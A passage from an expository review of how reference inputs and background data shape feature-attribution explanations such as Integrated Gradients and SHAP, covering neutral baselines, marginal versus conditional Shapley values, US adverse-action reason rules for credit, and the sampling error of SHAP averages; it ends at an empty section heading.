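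Larger models leave far more freedom in choosing a neutral input. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and requiring equal probabilities for 1,000 classes imposes only 999 conditions. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many inputs can share a neutral output, even in a network with a single layer. Every method of this kind therefore needs a further rule for choosing among them, and that rule can matter as much as the definition of neutrality.

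### Equal percentiles

Izzo and colleagues choose the reference by percentile. Their rule applies directly to a single-layer network, which computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a function that never decreases as the sum grows. They pick one number $p$ between 0 and 1. Each feature with a positive weight takes the value at percentile $p$ of its own distribution, and each feature with a negative weight takes the value at percentile $1 - p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 therefore moves every feature from the value that lowers the output most to the value that raises it most. If the output changes without jumps, it must pass through the neutral value at some $p$. In the two-pixel model, if every brightness from 0 to 1 is equally common, $p$ is 0.5 and the reference is gray.

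The rule treats all features alike and gives the same reference whatever units they are measured in, but it ignores correlations between them. If a price model has a positive weight for floor area and a negative one for the number of bedrooms, the reference may be an unusually large house with unusually few bedrooms. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues apply the rule backward through the layers, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

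Izzo and colleagues tested the rule on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted. One test replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much performance fell. Real observations gave the best rankings on the synthetic data, and the neutral reference did on the credit data. They conclude that the two rank features equally well. In another test they removed features step by step, and only the neutral reference brought the model steadily to even odds. This test favors the neutral reference almost by definition, since an input made up entirely of its values has even odds.

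### The nearest point on the decision boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, give each explained input its own reference. They want the nearest point at which a two-class model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each class, provided that the point lies in the region the training data occupy. Their search, called Informed Baseline Search, works as follows:

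1. Start from an input and compute the model's prediction.
2. Pick a random training example of the class that the model did not predict, and move toward it. The step is larger when the prediction is further from 0.5.
3. Repeat, changing the target class whenever the prediction changes, until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

Many runs produce many boundary points, and the closest one becomes the reference. A counterfactual goes further, to the other side of the boundary.

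Morasso and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the nearest point. One is that the straight line from that point to the explained input cannot cross the boundary again, because any other crossing would be closer to the input. By completeness, the scores from the stretch between two crossings sum to zero, but that stretch can still add a large positive score to one feature and a matching negative score to another. This reason is sound for the true nearest point, but a search that only samples the boundary may not find that point.

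Their other reason for choosing the nearest neutral point is that the attributions come out positive. The gradient at that point runs along the line to the input being explained, so each feature changes in the direction that favors the predicted class. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so all its attributions are positive, but in a nonlinear network the gradients can change sign further along the line.

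Positive scores are not necessarily better. In the two-pixel model, the nearest neutral point to (0.6, 0.8) is about (0.39, 0.66), which gives attributions of 0.62 and 0.28. Gray has the same output as that point but ranks the pixels in the opposite order. For the input (0.9, 0.1), the nearest-point rule gives 0.28 and 0.12, while gray gives 1.2 and −0.8. Pixel $b$ is almost black in that image and lowers the output, but the nearest-point scores don't show this.

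In any linear model, this rule divides the total in proportion to the squared weights, so the features rank in the same order for every input. Unlike percentiles, the ranking also depends on units. If someone records $b$ on a scale from 0 to 10, its weight falls to 0.2, and its attribution for the original input drops from 0.28 to 0.004.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search only on synthetic data. In two datasets with two features each, it found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a method that computes boundaries exactly in two dimensions. They also generated 2,500 artificial brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information about the class. Using the nearest boundary points as references gave only positive scores, while a randomly chosen reference gave both positive and negative scores. They compared the attribution maps by sign and appearance but did not score them against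 the 53 features known to be informative. Their results support the search as a way to find the boundary, but provide little evidence on whether the nearest point gives accurate attributions.

### Equal probabilities for every class

Tan measures how uncertain a classifier's prediction is by its entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. Tan adjusts an image in small steps that raise the entropy and uses the result as the reference for every input to that model. Which neutral image results depends on the optimizer, and a different starting image would generally lead to a different reference.

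Tan scored references with a new deletion test, which replaces deleted pixels with those of the maximum-entropy image and tracks the entropy. This test should favor the maximum-entropy reference, but the results were mixed. On a simple digit network, the maximum-entropy reference scored 0.321, against 0.274 for the best existing references. On a convolutional digit network, it scored 0.511, below an all-zero image at 0.531. A version of it with the same value for every pixel scored 0.542. On a network for small color photographs, it scored 0.445, slightly below Gaussian noise at 0.451.

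Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, also use equal probabilities, but they specify only the reference prediction and let the reference image follow from it. Let $p_0$ be the model's prediction for the explained photograph and $u$ the uniform prediction, with a probability of 1/1,000 for each of 1,000 classes. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. FRInGe follows the shortest arc on this sphere:

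$$\sqrt{p(\alpha)} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_0} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{u}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two end points, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Successive points on the arc are target predictions, each less certain than the last. The method starts from the photograph and changes its pixels to bring the prediction close to each target in turn, with limits on how far the prediction and the pixels can move in one step. It then adds up the gradients along this series of images, as Integrated Gradients does along a straight line. The reference is the last image in the series.

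A model's output can be neutral even when the image still has content. When Martino and Tschiatschek ran a simplified version of their method on one photograph, the entropy changed substantially while the picture stayed close to the original, and the attributions were speckled. The full method therefore penalizes rough images and rough changes. This penalty improved most of the scores, but it imposes a preference about how images should look, which defining the reference by its output was supposed to avoid.

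The final image may also miss its target. The limit on pixel changes tends to increase the miss, but even without it, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target was 2.4 for ResNet-50, where 0 is a perfect match and 6.9 is complete certainty about one class. A prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes would have a similar divergence. For ResNet-18, a smaller network, the divergence was only 0.15. With the limit in place, the sum of the attributions for ResNet-50 differed from the correct total by 42% on average, far more than the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

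Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six networks. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18. The magnitude-aligned score also measures whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence. FRInGe-B is a version that needs less computation and requires a probability of 1/1,000 only for the explained class. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a series of blurred copies of the photograph.

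| Method | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.095 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.096 |

FRInGe had the highest average magnitude-aligned insertion score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks. The blur method scored best on ordinary insertion and deletion, perhaps because these tests also blur pixels. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, about 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

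These results can't show that equal probabilities make a good reference, because FRInGe also changes the path. Kavak and Wachinger raised the same objection to generative methods. FRInGe-B did better than FRInGe on insertion and deletion for five networks, although it does not require equal probabilities among the other 999 classes. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the two versions separately, which could explain the difference, but the comparison gives no evidence that a fully uniform prediction helps.

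### Real observations near the average prediction

Hentschel avoids artificial references by averaging over real observations. For each training example $x_i$, the method compares the prediction $f(x_i)$ with the neutral value $f_0$ and assigns a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f(x_i) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

where a small $\tau$ restricts the weight to examples with nearly neutral predictions. A final adjustment makes the weighted average prediction exactly $f_0$. The attribution is then the weighted average of the Integrated Gradients scores against these examples. Hentschel calls the method Canonical Integrated Gradients, and *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) makes the same case for Shapley values.

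A synthetic example shows how Hentschel's method differs from expected gradients, which weights all training examples equally. The model is $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the average input, (0, 0), has an output of 1, so it is not neutral. Across a million explained inputs, expected gradients gave each feature an average attribution of 0. Hentschel's method gave 0.44 to $x_1$ and −0.44 to $x_2$, because inputs with an output near 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$ than the average input. Both methods divide the same total between the features, so neutrality is not a reason to prefer either one.

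Hentschel therefore needs a separate reason to prefer individually neutral observations to a whole dataset that is neutral on average, and argues that they match the question of why the prediction is not neutral. This is reasonable when such observations exist, as they usually do in regression, but less convincing for an accurate classifier. Hentschel's digit network was right on 98.1% of test images and gave the correct digit a high probability on most of them, so few images can have received similar probabilities for all ten digits. The method still assigned weights, equivalent to about 341 equally weighted images out of 1,257. That group is neutral on average, but it probably includes many images for which the network gives one digit a high probability.

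The choice of reference still affected individual explanations. Hentschel's method and expected gradients agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of 540 test images, although their average importance scores for each pixel had a correlation of 0.989. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the correlation was 0.996, yet the top feature differed for roughly one house in six. Hentschel's method explained 1,000 predictions on the housing data in 1.5 seconds, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients, because it used 123 references instead of 1,000. None of the experiments tests which explanation is more accurate, and Hentschel measures the "bias" of other references against the new method.

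### Tests on tables and on a chaotic system

In an earlier study, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six types of reference with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets, including credit card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's classification score fell. Averages of training examples, constant values, blurred inputs and noisy copies of the input all did well in many cases, but none was best everywhere. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, often did little better than random. Haug and colleagues suspect that references work better when they resemble the data. They left out the decision-boundary reference because it had no public code, so their study doesn't show whether a neutral output helps.

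A regression model, such as one that predicts temperature, has no classes or decision boundary, so some of the options for choosing a reference don't apply. The average input is still an option, but it may be impossible. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state of the Lorenz-63 system as the reference for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The system's states trace out a shape like a butterfly's two wings, and they warn that a mean state may never occur. They suggest that a weather forecaster could use the normal conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts.

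Higgs and colleagues also calculated attributions directly from the system's known equations, without the neural network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP each closely matched the equation-based attributions of the same type, agreeing in sign in at least 90% of the cases compared. But the equation-based attributions use the Integrated Gradients formula, which itself needs a reference. The match therefore suggests that the network learned much of the system's behavior, but it isn't evidence that the mean state was the right reference.

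Hentschel's weighting would replace the mean state with states that occurred. But the Lorenz-63 network forecasts three quantities, and a state with an average forecast for one may have an extreme forecast for another. A researcher would have to use different references for each quantity or accept states that are only roughly neutral for all three.

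## Background data for explaining hiring and loan decisions

Employers and lenders can use records of earlier applicants as background data, since job and loan applications have no obvious equivalent of a gray image. The explanation depends on which applicants they choose. For example, a lender can compare a rejected applicant with everyone who applied, with everyone it accepted, or with the people it only just accepted, and each comparison may suggest different reasons for the rejection.

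### A mover compared with other applicants

Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model considers whether each applicant is male and whether they lift well. It recommends hiring (an output of 1) only if both are true. The input being explained is a man who lifts well, written (1, 1). The background data is 10% women who lift poorly, 40% men who lift poorly and 50% men who lift well, with no women who lift well.

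If the reference is a woman who lifts poorly, switching either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and switching the other as well raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the reference is a man who lifts poorly, only lifting differs, so it receives the whole difference of 1. If the reference is a man who also lifts well, the output doesn't change, and both features receive 0.

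| Reference | Weight | Output at reference | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who lifts poorly (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man who lifts poorly (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man who lifts well (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Being male receives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting well receives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. This illustrates Merrick and Taly's averaging theorem, which holds for every model and every set of references. If $\phi_i(x, r)$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ against the single reference $r$, and $D$ is the distribution of references, then

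$$\phi_i(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[\phi_i(x, r)\big].$$

The Shapley formula multiplies differences between outputs by fixed weights and adds them up. Averaging the outputs over the references first therefore gives the same result as applying the formula to each reference and averaging the results.

Lifting receives nine times as much credit as being male, although the model treats the two features alike and the man has the value 1 for both. This happens because 90% of the references are men, so his sex rarely distinguishes him from them. Merrick and Taly regard this imbalance as an artifact of the background data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the same kind of result in another example. They argue that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output, and that a value exactly at its average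 contributes nothing.

That defense is sound if the question is how this man differs from the other applicants. But an auditor would be badly wrong to conclude from the 0.05 that sex hardly matters, since the model never recommends a woman. If the company used only male applicants as background data, the attribution for being male would be exactly 0.

### Marginal and conditional filling-in

The calculation above filled in missing features *marginally*. Until a feature switches to the explained applicant's value, the model receives the value of a randomly chosen reference, whatever the other features are. The *conditional* method takes missing values only from people who share the features that have already switched. For a set $S$ of switched features, the two methods use these averages:

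$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[f(x_S, R_{\bar S}) \mid R_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ contains the values of the features in $S$ for the applicant whose decision is being explained, $R$ is a person drawn at random from the background data, and $R_{\bar S}$ contains that person's values for all other features. The Shapley formula then uses $v(S)$ instead of the model's output at a single composite input.

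The marginal and conditional methods can differ on whether a feature matters. Suppose the company's model ignores lifting, recommends every man, and recommends 90% of the people in the background data. For a man who lifts well, the marginal method gives 0.1 to being male and 0 to lifting. With the conditional method, learning first that he lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Learning next that he is male adds nothing. In the other order, being male adds 0.1 and lifting adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.05, although the model never uses lifting.

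The table includes a third model, which ignores sex and recommends everyone who lifts well.

| The model recommends | Male, marginal | Lifting, marginal | Male, conditional | Lifting, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who lift well | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All men | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Everyone who lifts well | 0 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The conditional attributions are the same for a hiring model that excludes all women and one that ignores sex. The two models differ only in how they treat women who lift well, but the background data contain no such women, and the conditional method uses only combinations that occur in the data. The marginal method can distinguish the models because it runs them on a woman's sex combined with a man's lifting ability.

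The averaging theorem does not cover the conditional method because that method's pool of references shrinks during the calculation. The pool starts with everyone, but once the calculation fixes a male applicant's sex, only men remain. No single set of references with fixed weights gives the same attributions.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the marginal method. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that a model receives. Changing jobs may change someone's income, but a clerk can enter a different job in the lender's software without changing the income field, and the model will respond only to the new entry. If the aim is to explain the algorithm, its inputs are the causes, and setting some of them should leave the distribution of the others unchanged. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, this is the intervention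 $do(X_S = x_S)$, under which the model's expected output is the marginal average. The argument requires no knowledge of how job and income affect each other in reality.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages in 2017 and proposed marginal averages as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages, and that researchers who looked for better conditional estimates were therefore working on the wrong problem.

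Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal and conditional attributions are both useful. They call marginal attributions true to the model because these credit only features that the model uses. Conditional attributions share credit among features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data. They argue that a rejected borrower needs marginal attributions, since the bank's model made the decision.

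They tested this on records from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site, with a logistic regression that predicted whether a borrower would default. They used each method to rank each applicant's features, then replaced up to ten of them with their dataset averages, one at a time in order of rank. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

This result was nearly inevitable because, as Chen and colleagues recognize, a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is exactly how far the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. The test confirms that marginal attributions describe the model, but not that a borrower who acted on them would be better off, because a real change to one feature can alter others. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, cites a proof that advice that ignores causes is certain to work only if the features to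 be changed have no effect on others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another kind of attribution for such purposes, which uses known causal relationships to estimate a feature's total effect, including its effects through other features.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the conditional method with an example from biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because genes that the lasso had dropped could still receive credit. Marginal attributions also spread credit across correlated features if the lasso is replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights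 over such features.

Credit for unused features could also help detect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received conditional credit, although the model did not use it. Similarly, a lender might leave sex out of its model while other features stand in for it, and a conditional attribution to sex could reveal this. Chen and colleagues add that simply checking correlations can also find such stand-ins. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who finds credit for a forbidden feature may wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

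Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. The simplest procedure keeps only people in the data who match the explained person on the features in $S$, and averages the model's output over them. When features are measured precisely, often nobody else matches on even one of them. The first feature in each order then narrows the group to the explained person alone, so it receives the whole difference between that person's output and the overall average. Since every feature comes first equally often, all features receive the same attribution, whatever the model.

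Sundararajan and Najmi found these problems in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional method gave credit to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made it give all ten identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and no rule determines the right threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two methods a controversy.

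### A uniqueness theorem for a single reference

Users of SHAP often justify it on the grounds that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem behind this claim is about games, and that a model can be turned into a game in several ways, each with its own Shapley values. In the hiring example, the marginal and conditional methods both compute Shapley values correctly, but for different games.

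They therefore prove a theorem about the model itself. It concerns *Baseline Shapley*, their name for the Shapley value against a single reference. Apart from some technical conditions, it is the only method with these five properties:

- A feature that the model does not use receives zero.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.
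- Changing a feature's units or zero point changes nothing, provided that the reference changes too.
- If the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution.
- Two features that play the same role in the model, and have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the reference, receive equal attributions.

The proof reduces attribution to the economic problem of dividing a shared cost. It shifts and flips the features so that the reference is zero and the explained input has no negative values. It then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each function behaves like a cost that grows with the participants' demands, and Friedman and Moulin had already proved that only one way of sharing such costs has the required properties.

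The theorem takes the reference as given, so it doesn't help us choose between a woman who lifts poorly and a man who lifts poorly as the reference. Its conclusion also depends on the list of properties. If we replace the fourth with a requirement that credit be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on their sum and the reference is zero, Integrated Gradients becomes the unique method. Averaging over background data preserves the first four properties but can break the last. For example, the mover's two features play equal roles in the model but receive 0.05 and 0.45.

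### A rejected borrower and two comparison groups

Merrick and Taly also tried different comparison groups on real loan data. They trained a model made up of many small decision trees to predict defaults in Lending Club records from five features. They picked a borrower with a high income whose predicted probability of default was 0.28, high enough for a refusal. They explained this prediction twice, first against all applications and then against those the lender would accept.

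| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average prediction for the references | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Recently opened accounts have the largest attribution in both columns, but they make up about three quarters of the total when the comparison is with all applications and only half when it is with accepted ones. The borrower's debts, credit score and income seem irrelevant in the first comparison and add up to 0.07 in the second. Merrick and Taly prefer the comparison with accepted applications, because a borrower who asks about a refusal has little interest in how they differ from other rejected people.

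The zero for the debt-to-income ratio in the first column is an average of positive and negative scores that cancel out. When Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five groups by the attributions each produced, the ratio's average attribution ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 across the groups.

They found a more striking case in census records. A model estimated that one highly educated person had a probability of only about 0.06 of earning more than $50,000 a year. The table shows three of the five features, with the references again sorted into groups. The last row uses artificial people whose features take random values, each equally likely.

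| References | Share of data | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
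| Random values | | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.79 |

Education appears unimportant when the explained person is compared with everyone, but it is the main reason for the low prediction in the comparison with group 5, and it raises the prediction in the comparison with group 4. More than half of the references are in group 2 and resemble the person so closely that they contribute almost nothing.

With random references, nearly all the attribution goes to capital gains. This person had none, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but a random draw almost never produces exactly zero. The method therefore compares this person with profiles that rarely occur in the data.

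These groups are partly a product of the method, since Merrick and Taly formed them from the attributions and chose the number five arbitrarily. They also explained only a few predictions and did not test whether borrowers or loan officers understood one explanation better than another. Their evidence shows that the explanation depends on the comparison group, but it does not establish which group to use.

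### Letting the question choose the reference

Merrick and Taly draw on psychology for this argument. People usually ask for an explanation when an outcome surprises them, and they explain it by contrast with an outcome they would have found normal. A student who asks why an essay received a B+ probably wants to know what separates it from an A−, the next grade up, so the references should be the A− essays rather than all the essays. The user should therefore state the contrast first and choose the references to match. This conflicts with the search for a neutral reference, because explaining why an applicant was rejected rather than accepted calls for accepted applicants as references, and they are far from neutral.

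Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) reach the same view with different groups in *Do Not Explain Without Context*. They explained a credit model's prediction for a customer who had defaulted, although the model had rated their risk as roughly typical. Monthly income was the most important feature when the references were all customers or only those who had repaid. When the references were only customers who had defaulted, late payments and use of revolving credit (such as credit cards) became more important than income, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign.

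Woźnica and colleagues recommend using defaulters as the background data here, because the bank would want to know why the model had not predicted a higher risk for this customer. A refused applicant would more naturally choose accepted applicants. The bank and the applicant could use the same model and records, and both would get correct answers.

The sign of a feature's score can depend on the comparison group. Woźnica and colleagues explained a model's estimate of a football goalkeeper's market value. His reflexes rating of 82 raised the estimate compared with all players, raised it less compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it compared with the best goalkeepers. Only the last comparison is much use to someone who wants to know how to become more valuable.

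Watson goes further and lets the user's preferences help select the references. He imagines two patients with identical medical records and the same predicted course of diabetes. One would rather eat less fat and the other fewer carbohydrates. With references chosen to suit the first patient, body mass index receives an attribution of 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2. With references chosen to suit the second, the attributions are 42.6 and 66.9. In his view, a good explanation helps the person who asked for it make a decision, so no single explanation is best for everyone, but not just any explanation will do.

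That standard works well when the person who asks also chooses the references. In lending, the company that made the decision usually chooses them, and its interests may differ from the borrower's. Even a reference chosen to help the borrower can hide discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a rejected borrower a reference with the same fixed characteristics, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the borrower can change. But age then receives an attribution of zero even if the model penalizes it heavily, so a borrower who suspects age discrimination needs a reference of a different age.

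### Composite inputs that describe impossible people

The marginal method can combine a teenager's age with a grandmother's other features, creating a teenage grandmother, Watson's example of an impossible combination. Critics object that the model's output for such people may be arbitrary, yet it still affects the explanation for a real applicant.

Janzing and colleagues would reply that the model does produce an output for the impossible person, and that this output is a fact about the model. Watson agrees in the case of an audit, because the auditor wants to know what the model has learned, including how it behaves on unusual inputs. He recommends conditional filling-in when the aim is to check whether a model works on realistic cases, since penalizing a model for failing on people who cannot exist would be unfair.

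The hiring example shows that a combination missing from the data can still be possible. The composite that exposed the ban on women was a woman who lifts well. The background data contained no such applicant, but one could apply tomorrow. A rule that excluded every combination missing from the data would have excluded the most informative one. A teenage grandmother is not as informative a composite, because the company will never have to decide on her application. Both combinations have a frequency of zero, so the auditor needs knowledge of the world, not just a statistical method, to tell them apart.

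Narrowing the comparison group to people who resemble the borrower in age and family circumstances produces fewer strange combinations. But mixing the incomes and debts of two accepted borrowers can still produce someone whose debts no bank would have allowed on that income.

### Reasons for refusal under US credit rules

Lenders in the United States had to choose comparison groups long before SHAP existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress intended this requirement to discourage lenders from discriminating and to show rejected applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient".

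The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the official interpretation of the rule, describes two ways to select the reasons when a scoring system has led to the refusal. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, taken either over applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or over all applicants. Lenders may also use any method that produces results substantially similar to either.

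The reasons for a decision can differ depending on which of the two groups is used as background data. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and requires a total of 85, and an applicant scores 60.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
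| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 87 | 27 | 100 | 40 |

Payment history is the main reason in the first comparison, and income in the second. The lender may report either.

For a scorecard like this one, both methods are equivalent to marginal Shapley values. If the total score is a sum of separate points, $f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x_i)$, the attribution of factor $i$ against background data $D$ is

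$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[s_i(r_i)\big],$$

which is the shortfall with a minus sign. The methods in the commentary differ only in the choice of $D$.

Applicants who just passed are real people with scores near the decision threshold, which Izzo and colleagues took as the neutral output. Hentschel's weighting would favor similar people if the neutral value were set to the passing score, but it would also include some who just failed. The accepted borrowers that Merrick and Taly used are a different group. Their average predicted risk was 0.05, and many were probably far from the threshold. Merrick and Taly's example of the B+ and the A− is closer to the commentary's group of applicants who just passed. That group is also the better choice for a borrower who wants to know what was missing for approval.

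The commentary is harder to apply to newer models. A neural network or a large set of decision trees does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender has no factor averages to compare. Shapley values can replace the points, but the commentary does not mention them, and the lender would have to argue that they give substantially similar results. The commentary also requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. This favors the marginal method, because conditional attributions can assign credit to a factor that played no part in the score.

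Both methods remain in the version of the commentary that took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Orrick, in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), lists three main changes to the rule, none of which concerns the selection of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed provisions that supported liability for policies with unequal effects on different groups, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted certain special lending programs.

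The CFPB (2022) confirmed in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons.

The notice sent to a borrower can be very short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may simply say "length of residence". If it says "income", the borrower cannot tell whether the lender compared their income with the average for all applicants or for those who only just qualified.

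## How sampling and manipulation of background data change SHAP explanations

A lender that compares a rejected borrower with accepted applicants still has to choose which accepted applicants to use. Computing time generally grows with the number of references, so software often uses a small random sample. Some programs in the SHAP library draw 100 rows at random from any larger dataset, as Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. A different sample of 100 gives different attributions, even if the model, the borrower and the comparison group stay the same. Someone can also choose the rows deliberately to try to get a particular answer.

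### A bike-rental forecast with 100 references

Merrick and Taly measured the effect of random sampling on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. They explained one forecast of 210 rentals. Against 100 random references, the hour received an average attribution of −10 and the working day 8. To find out how far to trust these averages, they calculated 95% confidence intervals:

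$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of references, $\bar\phi_i$ is the average of feature $i$'s single-reference attributions, and $s_i$ is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Dividing $s_i$ by $\sqrt{N}$ gives the standard error, the typical gap between the average for a random sample and the average for all the data. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. If an analyst drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average for all the data.

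The formula works because a marginal Shapley value is an average of Shapley values that each use a single reference, so the ordinary statistics of averages apply. The formula needs no extra Shapley calculations. When a model has too many features for exact calculation, software also samples the orders in which features switch between their reference and input values. If it draws these orders independently for each reference, the same formula covers the error from sampling both references and orders.

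| Feature | Interval with 100 references | Interval with the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

With 100 references, both intervals include zero, so we can't tell from this sample whether either feature raised or lowered the forecast. The full test set suggests that the estimate of −10 for the hour had the wrong sign and that the estimate of 8 for the working day was at least four times too high. The interval for the hour became ten times narrower, which requires about 100 times as many references. These intervals reflect only sampling error and don't show whether the test set was the right comparison group.

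### A small average can hide large effects

Even a precise average can hide how much a model uses a feature. Merrick and Taly found that the hour had the largest attribution, ignoring signs, in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons. But its average attribution over all the data was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, because its positive and negative attributions almost canceled out.

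For example, suppose that half of the references come from quiet nights and half from rush hours, and that an hour adds 150 rentals compared with the quiet nights and subtracts 144 compared with the rush hours. The average is 3, although the hour matters a great deal in every comparison. The real spread was similar, as the interval for 100 references implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals.

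Adding references narrows the interval around the average but does not reduce this spread. A model may still rely on a feature whose average attribution is small, as with the mover's sex in the hiring example. Merrick and Taly advise analysts to plot the single-reference attributions, or at least report their variance, before relying on the average.

### Five runs of the same explanation

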